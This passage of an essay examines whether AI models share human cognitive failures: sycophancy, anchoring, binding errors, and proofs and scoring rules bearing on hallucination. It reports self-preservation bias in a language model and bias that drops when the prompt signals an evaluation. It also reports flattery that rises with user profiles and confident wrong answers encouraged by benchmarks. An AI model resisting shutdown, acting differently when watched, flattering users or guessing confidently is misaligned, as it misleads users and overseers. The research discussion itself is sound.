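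Internal evidence can also show whether similar behaviours depend on the same processing. Yang and colleagues extracted their direction from choices between two options, yet it also changed open-ended advice in at least some models, so the two kinds of sycophancy must share some processing. They don't seem to share all of it, because in all three models sycophancy on the factual test was lower after training on the instruction data than after pretraining, while flattery was much higher. "Sycophancy" may therefore be too broad a category to treat as one failure.

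Comparing a model's processing with a person's is much harder. None of these studies measured anything in people, and where a model's mechanism is known, it doesn't look very human. Psychologists usually explain why people remember the beginning and end of a list by how items enter and leave memory. Mixing words across layers under a causal mask also favours the first item, but it is a different process.

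### When a bias comes back

Experiments that change the training or the design are much better at showing that a failure is avoidable than at showing that it is unavoidable. A single system that does the task without failing, under the stated limits, shows that the failure is avoidable. Failed attempts to remove a bias are much weaker evidence that it is unavoidable, because the next attempt might succeed.

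But a success in one setting may not carry over to another. Song and colleagues report that cognitive biases often return when the context shifts, even after developers have reduced them. A bias can also seem to disappear because the model behaves differently when tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of the model Qwen3-30B with the same pretraining. The version trained to reason at length showed 43.4 points less self-preservation bias than the ordinary one. However, the reasoning version's bias also fell sharply when the prompt contained signs of an evaluation, and the ordinary version's did not. Some of the apparent improvement from the later training may therefore vanish when the prompt contains no such signs.

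Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much context affects inappropriate agreement by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message, as an assistant with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. A profile of a different person made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile was smaller when a long conversation separated it from the message.

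A developer who tested a model only without profiles would therefore have underestimated its sycophancy. But the increase ranged from 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini to 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, so even whether this bias tends to come back depends heavily on how developers build and train the model.

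## Failures derived from limited time, memory and data

Failed attempts to remove a bias are only weak evidence that it is unavoidable. A more direct argument is to derive the failure from a limit on time, memory or data. Researchers work out the best behaviour under that limit, show that it includes the failure, and then check that the limit applies to both people and the AI system.

Behaviour is *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited time, memory or data, even where the result departs from the ideal answer.

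### When a biased estimate is better

The simplest example involves limited data. Suppose a scientist wants to measure a quantity whose true value is 3. Her instrument is right on average, but its readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If she estimated the value many times from fresh readings, her average squared error would be:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

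Bias is how far her estimates are from the truth on average, and variance measures how much they differ from one set of readings to the next. (If she wanted to predict the next reading instead of the true value, the noise in that reading would add a third term, which no method could remove.)

With four readings, the plain average has no bias, and its variance is 10² ÷ 4, or 25. If she halves the average, her estimates centre on 1.5 instead of 3, so the squared bias is 2.25. But halving also halves the scatter of her estimates, which divides the variance by four, to 6.25. Her expected squared error therefore falls from 25 to 8.5, even though her estimates are now systematically too low.

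The advantage disappears as she collects more data:

| Readings | Error of the plain average | Error of the halved average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 8.5 |
| 33 | 3.03 | 3.01 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 2.31 |

A bias that helps a learner when data is scarce can hurt it when data is plentiful. So if people have a bias because they learn from few examples, an AI system that learns from far more examples need not share it.

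Halving also works only because the true value is small, and a bias that helps in one environment can do a lot of damage in another. With four readings, the halved average beats the plain average if the true value lies within about 8.7 of zero. If the true value were 30, the halved average would have an error of 231.25. The scientist doesn't know the true value, so she needs some reason to expect a small one, such as experience with similar quantities.

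She could avoid the bias by reporting the plain average, but the calculation shows that with four readings an unbiased estimate can't have an error as low as 8.5. A derivation like this therefore proves a failure unavoidable only if the stated limits include how well the system must do overall.

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) defends human rules of thumb by reviewing cases in which using less information, computation and time makes people's inferences more accurate. Researchers had usually treated such rules as a second-best solution that saves effort at the expense of accuracy. In an example adapted from *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, an analyst wants to predict dropout rates at schools. Leaving out a relevant factor biases her predictions, but if she includes an irrelevant one, such as the school colours, it may happen to match the dropout rates in her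 sample and make her predictions for other schools worse.

It matters which resource is scarce. If people ignore information because they have too few examples to learn how to use it, a faster brain wouldn't change what they should do, but more examples would. A powerful computer with the same few examples might also do best to ignore the information.

### Which human limits apply to machines

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that limits on time, computation and communication give human intelligence its character. People must learn everything they know in less than a million hours, each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths derives familiar human traits from these limits, including fast learning from a few examples, breaking problems into parts, and teaching.

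Machines face these limits to a lesser degree than humans do. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion words and word fragments, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Developers can also add computing power, or copy what one system has learned into another.

Researchers have computed the shortest solution to a Rubik's cube from every position. It never takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and go through subgoals such as completing one side. Griffiths argues that these subgoals result from limited computation, and that a system with enough of it could plan all the way to the end. Someone who had only watched people might still think that subgoals are essential to intelligence.

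The same reasoning applies to human errors. In the choice of flats, for example, most models avoided an error that depends on people's limited memory. But some machines face similar limits. Software may have to adapt to a new user after a few examples, and a driving system has to respond in time. Griffiths suggests that a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would face many of the same limits as people, and might come to resemble them. If he is right, Feynman's "necessary weaknesses" result from particular limits on intelligence rather than from intelligence in general.

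### Anchoring and the cost of thinking

Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to stay near a starting number, even an irrelevant one. Griffiths describes a theory that can explain errors of this type, called rational metareasoning, which treats how much to think as a decision in its own right. Ordinary decision theory recommends the action with the best expected result. A rational metareasoner chooses which computations to carry out, so as to maximise:

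expected value of the resulting action − cost of the computations

Lieder and Griffiths use the name "resource-rational analysis" for explaining human thought as the best use of limited computation.

A simple model shows how anchoring could follow from limited time. Suppose a woman would estimate 60 if she fully thought through everything she knows. Somebody has just mentioned 100, so she starts there and adjusts. Each step of thinking halves her remaining distance from 60. She loses one point for each unit of error and four points for the time and effort of each step.

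Her first step takes her to 80 and saves 20 points. The second takes her to 70 and saves 10, and the third takes her to 65 and saves 5. A fourth would save only 2.5 points, too few to justify the step, so she stops at 65. If she started from 20, she would stop at 55. The starting number changes her answer by 10, even though she stops at the best moment in both cases.

The size of the effect depends on the cost of each step:

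| Cost of a step | Answer starting from 100 | Answer starting from 20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.25 | 58.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| 12 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

If this model is right, people should anchor more when they are in a hurry and less when accuracy matters more to them.

Song and colleagues list several reports of anchoring in language models, but it is unclear whether the models are under the same limit as people. A model that answers immediately does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word and can't extend it. A model that writes a chain of thought can do more computation by writing more steps, with no downside unless its training penalised long answers. If too little computation causes the anchoring, the anchoring should shrink as the model takes more steps. It need not shrink if the model learned it from human writing, or if causal masking gives early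 words too much weight. Shrinking wouldn't settle the cause, though, because the model might be using the extra steps to correct anchoring it had learned from human writing.

### The binding problem

A better-studied candidate for a shared limit comes from vision and concerns binding, the psychologists' term for keeping track of which features belong to which object. A system that registered only the features in a picture of a red square and a blue circle would record "red, blue, square, circle". It would record the same for a blue square and a red circle, so it needs binding to tell the pictures apart.

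People usually match features to objects by attending to one object at a time. When they have to respond too quickly for that, they sometimes combine features of different objects. For example, they may report a red square when the picture contained a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call this error an illusory conjunction.

A visual system could avoid confusing the features of different objects by using a separate code for every combination of features, but it would need far more codes. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions are only 30 features, but they form 1,000 combinations. Separate codes would also make it hard to generalise, because nothing learned about red triangles would carry over to other red things. Reusing the same code for "red" in every red object solves both problems, but it risks confusion when several objects appear at once.

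Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested for errors of this kind in eight AI models, all now old, that work with both pictures and text. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer questions about pictures, and the other four generate pictures.

In an easy search task, four models had to say whether there was a green circle among up to 50 red ones. All four answered perfectly regardless of the number of red circles. In a harder version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so they could identify the target only by its combination of colour and shape. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Psychologists have long found the same contrast in people, who spot an odd colour at once but need longer to find a particular combination, and make more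 mistakes if rushed.

The models were also very accurate at counting up to about five objects, and much worse from six upwards. People can take in about four to six objects without counting them one by one. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. However, the prompt told the models to describe every object before giving the total. A model could easily lose its place in a list of twelve identical red circles, so the instructions might explain part of this difference.

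Describing crowded scenes was a more specific test. Campbell and colleagues counted the groups of three objects in each scene in which one pair shared one feature and another pair shared a different one. An example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where a system that mixes up features might report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most such groups.

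Finally, the models had to match pairs of objects by whether they shared a colour or shape. Putting each pair in a separate image should reduce the confusion. This raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 85 to 100 per cent at listing all the features and from 91 to 99 per cent at matching. Gemini's matching accuracy rose only from 56 to 60 per cent. Since Gemini listed all the features perfectly even from a single image, its trouble with matching probably had another cause.

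Campbell and colleagues compared the models with human limits from earlier research, and those limits apply to people who have to respond quickly. People can count 20 shapes if they have enough time. The models therefore share a failure with people in a hurry, on a task that people normally do successfully.

The models are unlikely to have copied binding errors from human writing. People who write about pictures can usually look at them for as long as they like, so few texts contain illusory conjunctions. Binding errors are therefore a much better candidate for convergence than belief bias, which is common in human argument.

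### Deriving the limit from shared codes

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can remember about seven digits and have similar limits when identifying tones and judging how many items are in a display. He could not convince himself that the similarity was more than a coincidence. Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that a single trade-off explains all three limits.

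Generalising requires similar codes for similar things. For instance, someone who knows that red berries are poisonous should be wary of orange ones too. But similar codes are easier to confuse. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 items a code of 1,000 ones and zeros. If it assigns the codes at random, any two will differ in about 500 places. If it spaces the codes evenly along a line, so that similar items have similar codes, neighbours will differ in only one place, and a single error can turn one item into another.

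Frankland and colleagues simulated an agent with 65,536 possible items, each with two features. The agent saw a set of items, received one feature of one item, and had to report that item's other feature. When the codes were distinct, it could do this even with 256 items in the set. As the codes became more similar, its performance fell towards a limit of about 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight items, regardless of the set's size. The two features of each item were already bound together, so similarity between codes limited the agent even without a binding failure.

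They also built a neural network that binds features and tested it on versions of Miller's tasks. It remembered up to three or four coloured squares almost perfectly but did much worse with more, as people do. An earlier version of the work, *Curse of Compositionality* by Frankland, Webb and Cohen, concludes that the human mind is optimised for efficient generalisation at the expense of processing capacity.

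If this is right, AI systems that generalise well should have similar limits despite their enormous resources. This need not contradict Griffiths, who expects machines to lack many human traits because they have more resources. He describes limits that developers can relax by buying more data or computing power, whereas Frankland and colleagues describe a conflict between two uses of the same codes, which a bigger system still has as long as it relies on those codes to generalise.

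The trade-off between telling items apart and generalising depends on noise. Frankland and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that without any noise, the same codes are best for both. An earlier version of their simulation produced the trade-off by accident, because the computer rounded its numbers. They argue that no real system could be precise enough to avoid the trade-off, but leave some of the supporting analysis for a later update.

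Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, prove a simplified version of the trade-off. Suppose a system treats a share *b* of all possible items as similar to any given item, and can't tell how different the rest are. It sees two items and then a copy of one of them, and has to say which one it was. If the other item is dissimilar, the system is right. If both look similar, it has to guess, so it is wrong half the time:

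chance of identifying correctly = 1 − *b*/2

To test generalisation, the system sees two items and a new third one, and has to say which of the two is closer to it. It knows the answer only if exactly one of them falls within its range of similarity, and otherwise guesses. If the items are evenly spread:

chance of generalising correctly = 1/2 + *b*(1 − *b*)

With *n* items to choose from, the chance of identifying the right one becomes (1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) ÷ *nb*. These formulas give the following results for a narrow and a broad range of similarity:

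| Share treated as similar | Generalising, 2 items | Identifying, 2 items | Identifying, 4 items | Identifying, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |

The system that generalises better is much worse at keeping several items apart. The formula gives a steady decline in performance from two items onwards, but people are almost perfect with three or four coloured squares. The formula may explain why there is a limit, but it doesn't explain how human performance changes with the number of items.

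Nurisso and colleagues found the trade-off in a network trained on pictures of birds. Giving more weight to judging which species were closely related made the network better at that and worse at telling species apart. In language models, they showed only that similarity judgements have a limited range. They asked three small models which of two people was born closer to a given year, and the models did worse when that year was far from both birth dates. A system that subtracted the years would not have this limit, so the limit applies to one way of comparing the dates rather than to the task.

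They also concede that they have not shown the trade-off itself in large language or vision-language models and that their theorems do not cover codes that combine separate features. The theorems therefore don't prove that binding errors are unavoidable.

Binding errors can be avoided in several known ways. Looking at objects one at a time prevents them but takes longer. Practice also helps, because people can learn a dedicated code for a combination they meet often, as when a reader sees a familiar word as a unit rather than a string of letters. Campbell and colleagues mention AI designs that give each object its own slot in memory. These designs greatly improved visual reasoning without processing objects in turn, though nobody had built them at the scale of the large models. Binding errors are therefore unavoidable, if at all, only for a noisy system that must handle several unfamiliar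 objects at once with shared codes.

### Are the models really under this limit?

Campbell and colleagues infer from the binding errors that the models must use shared codes, because separate codes would not interfere with each other. This inference is reasonable if interference is the only plausible cause of the errors, but then the errors can't serve as independent evidence that shared codes cause them. Other causes are possible. Song and colleagues cite research that attributes language models' poor working memory to the attention mechanism, which spreads its focus too widely in complex tasks. That would make the failure design-bound.

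Researchers can avoid the circle by looking inside the models. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models keep objects apart with a kind of index based on each object's position, regardless of its appearance. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism, so the models have a way to bind features, but it sometimes fails. Frankland and colleagues would expect such failures even in a system that can bind. But developers may be able to repair the mechanism, and Assouel and colleagues think their results suggest ways to do so.

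*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that vision-language models are still markedly worse than the brain at binding, especially when objects crowd together or share features. The supporting studies it cites were published from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. The paper also introduces a measure of how much information about binding a model's internal activity contains, which researchers could use to look for the problem without relying on the model's answers.

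Frankland and colleagues also count language models' difficulty with nested sentences as support for their theory. This evidence is weaker than it seemed, because Lampinen found that a few worked examples brought models up to the human level.

Researchers still disagree about the nature of the limit on human working memory, as Sathe, Pavlick and Frank note in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*. The paper distinguishes "hard" limits set by anatomy from "soft" ones that arise from computation. If the human limit were mainly anatomical, people and models could have similar limits for different reasons.

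### Errors as accidents of history

A rival view holds that many human errors are not the best response to any constraint. Evolution can only modify what already exists, so it may leave an organism with a clumsy arrangement that works well enough. The psychologist Gary Marcus takes this view of the human mind in *Kluge*, named after the engineers' word for a crude but workable fix.

Nobody could derive the human eye's blind spot from the problem of seeing. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes the blind spot. An octopus faces the same problem with a similar eye, but its fibres run behind the retina, so it has no blind spot.

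If a human error is an accident of this kind, we should not expect an AI system to develop it independently. We can therefore test the two views on a system that is under the same limit as people but has had no chance to copy the error. Finding the error in such a system favours the limit as the explanation, while its absence favours historical accident. On this test, the binding errors count somewhat against the idea that illusory conjunctions are a quirk of the human brain.

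An error can also come partly from a limit and partly from history. The limit may explain why people need some shortcut, while history explains why they have this particular one. An AI system under the same limit would then probably take a shortcut too, but it might make different mistakes.

### Could the account fit any bias?

Critics can object that a clever theorist could invent a resource-rational explanation for almost any error. The theorist chooses the limit, the penalty for thinking and the environment, often after seeing what people do. In the anchoring model above, a suitable penalty per step can make the woman stop at 65, 70 or 80. If people adjusted too far instead, the theorist could say that errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. An account that can explain every result gives no reason to expect an AI system to share any particular failure.

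The reply is that a proper account must also predict how the failure changes when the limit changes. A theorist who has estimated the model's penalty for each step from one experiment must keep that estimate for the next. If she then doubles the reward for accuracy, the model yields a definite new prediction, which people's behavior may not match. Prystawski and Goodman's prediction about hurried people, for example, failed in the lights experiment.

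The explanation of binding errors meets this standard fairly well. Frankland and colleagues proposed their theory in 2021, before Campbell and colleagues tested the models. The theory implies that errors should depend on which features the objects share as well as on how many objects there are, and the models' errors depended on both. Several people worked on both papers, so the evidence would be stronger if it came from unconnected researchers.

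Campbell and colleagues make the riskier prediction that training a model further on pictures of many objects could reduce binding errors only by replacing the shared codes with separate ones, which would make the model worse at generalising. This would be wrong if developers trained a model to bind unfamiliar combinations correctly at a glance and it generalised as well as before. They would have to make sure that the model wasn't examining the objects one at a time, since the theory allows for that.

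## Proofs that some failure cannot be avoided

A failure that follows from limited resources may disappear if someone finds a way around the limits, as looking at objects one at a time avoids binding errors. A mathematical proof, however, can cover every possible machine, including those nobody has built. If intelligence has what Feynman called "necessary weaknesses", a proof would be the best way to show it.

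### What Gödel and Turing proved

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict the behaviour of all programs. Suppose a programmer has written a checker that reads any program and tries to predict whether it will eventually stop. The checker may answer "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know", and it is never wrong.

The programmer then writes a second program, the spoiler, which contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the spoiler's own code. If the checker outputs "runs forever", the spoiler stops. If the checker outputs anything else, or nothing, the spoiler runs forever.

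If the checker outputs "stops", the spoiler runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", the spoiler stops. A checker that is never wrong must therefore output "don't know" or nothing. The spoiler then runs forever, so "runs forever" was the right answer, but the checker could not give it. A better checker might classify this spoiler correctly, but the programmer could build a new spoiler around that checker.

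The logician Kurt Gödel had proved a related result about arithmetic in 1931. A machine that proves statements by applying fixed rules to fixed axioms is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. If such a machine is consistent and can handle basic arithmetic, there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel also showed that such a machine cannot prove its own consistency.

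### Turing's replies

By 20 February 1947, Turing had an answer to critics who concluded that a machine could never match a human mind. In a lecture that day, he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, which quotes the lecture, he also asked for "fair play" for the machine and wanted one that could learn from experience.

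The theorems apply to machines that never give a wrong answer. A checker that is allowed to guess can answer every question, including the one about the spoiler, but some of its answers will be wrong. The proof does not limit how useful the other answers could be.

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, added that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He also remarked that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. In the paper's sample conversation, a machine has to add 34,957 and 70,764. It pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing presumably meant the machine to be imitating a person, and if so, the mistake doesn't show a limit on what the machine could calculate.

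### Do people escape the limit?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that they do. For any machine that is claimed to be equivalent to a human mind, he argued, there is a truth that it cannot establish, such as the fact that its spoiler runs forever. A person who follows the argument can see that this is true, and so can do something the machine can't. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that mathematical understanding is not computation, and that the brain must use physical processes that no computer could simulate.

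The main objection is that the person has shown only that if the checker is never wrong, the spoiler runs forever. A machine can derive that too. To conclude that the spoiler does run forever, the person has to know that the checker is never wrong. When the checker is supposed to be equivalent to her own mind, this means knowing that her own reasoning is never wrong on such questions. If human reasoning were a consistent system of the kind Gödel's theorems cover, it could not prove this about itself.

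Feeling certain that a set of principles is consistent does not prove that it is. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on principles he took to be basic laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that they led to a contradiction. Penrose replied to objections of this sort that mathematicians can find and correct their errors. They may be able to, but nobody has shown that what is left after all the corrections would be consistent.

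People have spoilers too. Suppose somebody asks Lucas to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If he says no, the right answer was yes, and if he says yes, the right answer was no. If he stays silent, the right answer is no, as any bystander can point out. The bystander need not be cleverer than Lucas, since her only advantage is that the question isn't about her.

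The theorems therefore don't separate human intelligence from machine intelligence, unless someone can show that people aren't subject to them. But they still limit what software can do. A company that needs software to find every endless loop in its programs can't have it, and the fact that its engineers couldn't find every loop either doesn't help.

### Xu and colleagues' proof about hallucination

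Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, applied similar reasoning to language models. They treat a model as a program that turns every input into an output, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. The model learns from examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs, with no limit on the number of examples. They say it hallucinates if it still gets at least one input wrong however long it is trained.

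The proof lists all the models in some collection and then chooses the correct answers so that each model gets something wrong. Here is a version with three models and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | no | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes |
| Chosen truth | no | yes | no |

The truth differs from Model A's answer to the first question, Model B's answer to the second and Model C's answer to the third. The real list of models can be infinite, and it includes every model at every stage of its training. Xu and colleagues also show how to choose the truth so that every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

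The proof therefore shows that for every model there is *some* possible set of correct answers that the model would fail to match. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. This step is doubtful, because the correct answers in our world were not chosen to contradict any model.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple counterexample. A program could look up the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate in our world. It would hallucinate in a possible world where gold has a different symbol, but it only needs to work in ours.

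Xu and colleagues argue that even if a model sometimes says "I don't know", any answer it does give to a question outside its training examples is wrong in some possible world. By that standard, a person who predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow also hallucinates in some possible world. Philosophers have long known that past cases don't logically guarantee the next one, and this applies to anyone who learns from examples.

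Some of the hard problems they list exist in the real world, such as writing out every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings of 40 letters, and no model could write them all in a realistic amount of time. But most people use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, and a model that gives up halfway has not stated one.

They also say that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or search engine, because the model then gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites their work for the claim that hallucination is "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability", but then recommends external aids such as databases. A computer with a database is still a computer, and by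 Turing's theorem it still could not predict the behaviour of every program. So a limitation that a database relieves can't come from computability alone.

### When a system may decline to answer

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) counts only a wrong yes or no as a hallucination. Under this definition, a system that says "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, so the important measure is how many questions a system can answer yes or no without being wrong.

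Imamura's example is a consistent theory of arithmetic, which proves some statements, refutes others, and leaves the rest open. Imamura points out that, by classical results, no program that always responds can answer yes to everything the theory proves and no to everything it refutes, even if any response is acceptable for the rest. A program that always responds and is never wrong must therefore sometimes answer "I don't know" about a statement that the theory settles.

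A program that doesn't have to respond can do better by searching through all possible proofs and answering when it finds one, which it eventually will for every settled statement. On the open statements it will search forever, and a user who is still waiting can't tell whether an answer will ever come.

The result also depends on the subject. A program could in principle correctly settle every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Xu and colleagues still list this arithmetic among the problems on which models will hallucinate, because the time needed grows extremely fast as the statements get longer. The two papers are consistent because Xu and colleagues limit the time and Imamura doesn't. The failure is unavoidable only under the time limit, as with failures that ease with more resources.

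Imamura's theorem does not show how often a careful system would have to decline to answer. The system might have to decline only on statements that no user would ever ask about.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask one question half of the time, a second a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong is wrong about infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times because the others come up so rarely.

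Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. The first strengthens Xu and colleagues' result by showing that there is a single set of correct answers for which every possible program gets infinitely many questions wrong. The second holds for any set of correct answers and any pattern of questions. Given enough correct training examples that follow the same pattern as the questions, a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

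Suzuki and colleagues' method memorises the answers to all sufficiently short questions. If nearly all questions were at most 20 characters long and used only 26 letters and a space, their formula would require more than 10³⁰ training examples. They acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and they don't suggest building such a system. They conclude that where hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the training method.

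This is a good reply to Xu and colleagues' proof, which gives no error rate. But it is less reassuring in practice, because a failure that could be removed only with an impossible amount of data is still unavoidable.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, do give a rate of hallucination. They consider arbitrary facts, meaning ones that nobody could work out from others. An example is who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and that no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the others. They also assume that the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that pieces of information appear in its output about as often as in the kind of text it learned from.

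The argument uses an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the method estimates that her next sighting has about a 20 per cent chance of being a species she has never seen. In the same way, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how often new text would contain facts missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to produce claims missing from that text about as often, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and most of them are false.

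Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended this result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". In their example, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, we should expect a base model (one with pretraining but no post-training) to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

In the theorem itself, the 20 per cent is a share of all the training examples, not of the people in them. Suppose the data contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people who appear only once, and 800 are about 50 famous people who appear 16 times each. Then 80 per cent of the people appear only once, but the theorem uses 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20 per cent. The error rate likewise gives more weight to people who come up in more questions.

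The theorem also subtracts some corrections. With at least 99 per cent probability:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ *W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − miscalibration

Here *W* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays, *N* is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a perfectly calibrated model and a share of 20 per cent, the formula gives:

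| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 15.3% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

"At least about 20 per cent" is therefore a fair summary for very large collections of data. The minimum can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be about 19.9 per cent, plus a correction that shrinks as the data grows. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the relationship in a controlled setting with facts about films, and treats it as a qualitative guide for training, not a precise forecast.

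*Innovation* (2026) separates two implications of the earlier bound: that calibrated models must hallucinate at all, and that they must do so at about the rate at which facts are missing. The rate makes the result useful because it differs between kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in several places, such as bibliographies and personal web pages, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest that when a model does invent them, the cause may be something else, such as limited capacity.

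More data helps only if it reduces the share of facts that appear only once. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee applies only when there is so much data that hardly any question is new. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays steady however large the collection grows.

### Why the bound need not apply to finished models

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their proof applies to calibrated models, and developers can give up calibration. A lookup program that says "I don't know" to almost everything never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated because ordinary text contains many other answers.

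Pretraining naturally produces calibration, however. Developers train the model to give high probability to real text. If it gave too little probability overall to the statements it rates as likely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its score, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Published measurements on multiple-choice questions show that GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after post-training.

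"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why base models make some errors but not others. A model's own probabilities can be used to sort an equal mixture of true statements and random plausible falsehoods. The model's error rate in writing must be at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task, minus some corrections. Models rarely misspell words because correct spelling follows patterns that make it easy to recognise. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't recognise the right date unless the date appeared in its training data.

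The failure therefore depends on the system's design. It results from training a system to match a body of text and then using it to answer questions the text doesn't answer. A finished model can decline such questions or look up the answers.

Some readers have taken the 2025 paper to mean the opposite. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide, cites it and says that hallucinations are inevitable. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributes a similar view to OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists inevitability as a misconception, because models can abstain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions are unanswerable, and readers may have confused the two claims. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hallucinations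 being curable, but the lookup program is a valid counterexample regardless of that interest.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still hallucinate, even though they can abstain, because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

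They suggest telling the model how confident it needs to be to answer, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. When *t* is 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so it should abstain. A model that is 95 per cent sure would expect to score 0.5, so it should answer.

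OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model gave fewer wrong answers partly because it declined more often and partly because it was wrong less often when it did answer. But 54 per cent of the answers it gave were still wrong, so it declined much too rarely for a user who needs reliable answers.

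These models date from 2025. In 2026, Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, the highest score any model had achieved by then. When it lacked the answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If this means nine-tenths of the 43 per cent it failed to get right, it was wrong on a little under 39 per cent of all the questions and declined to answer only about one in twenty. This is a second-hand report of one model on one test, and later models may do better.

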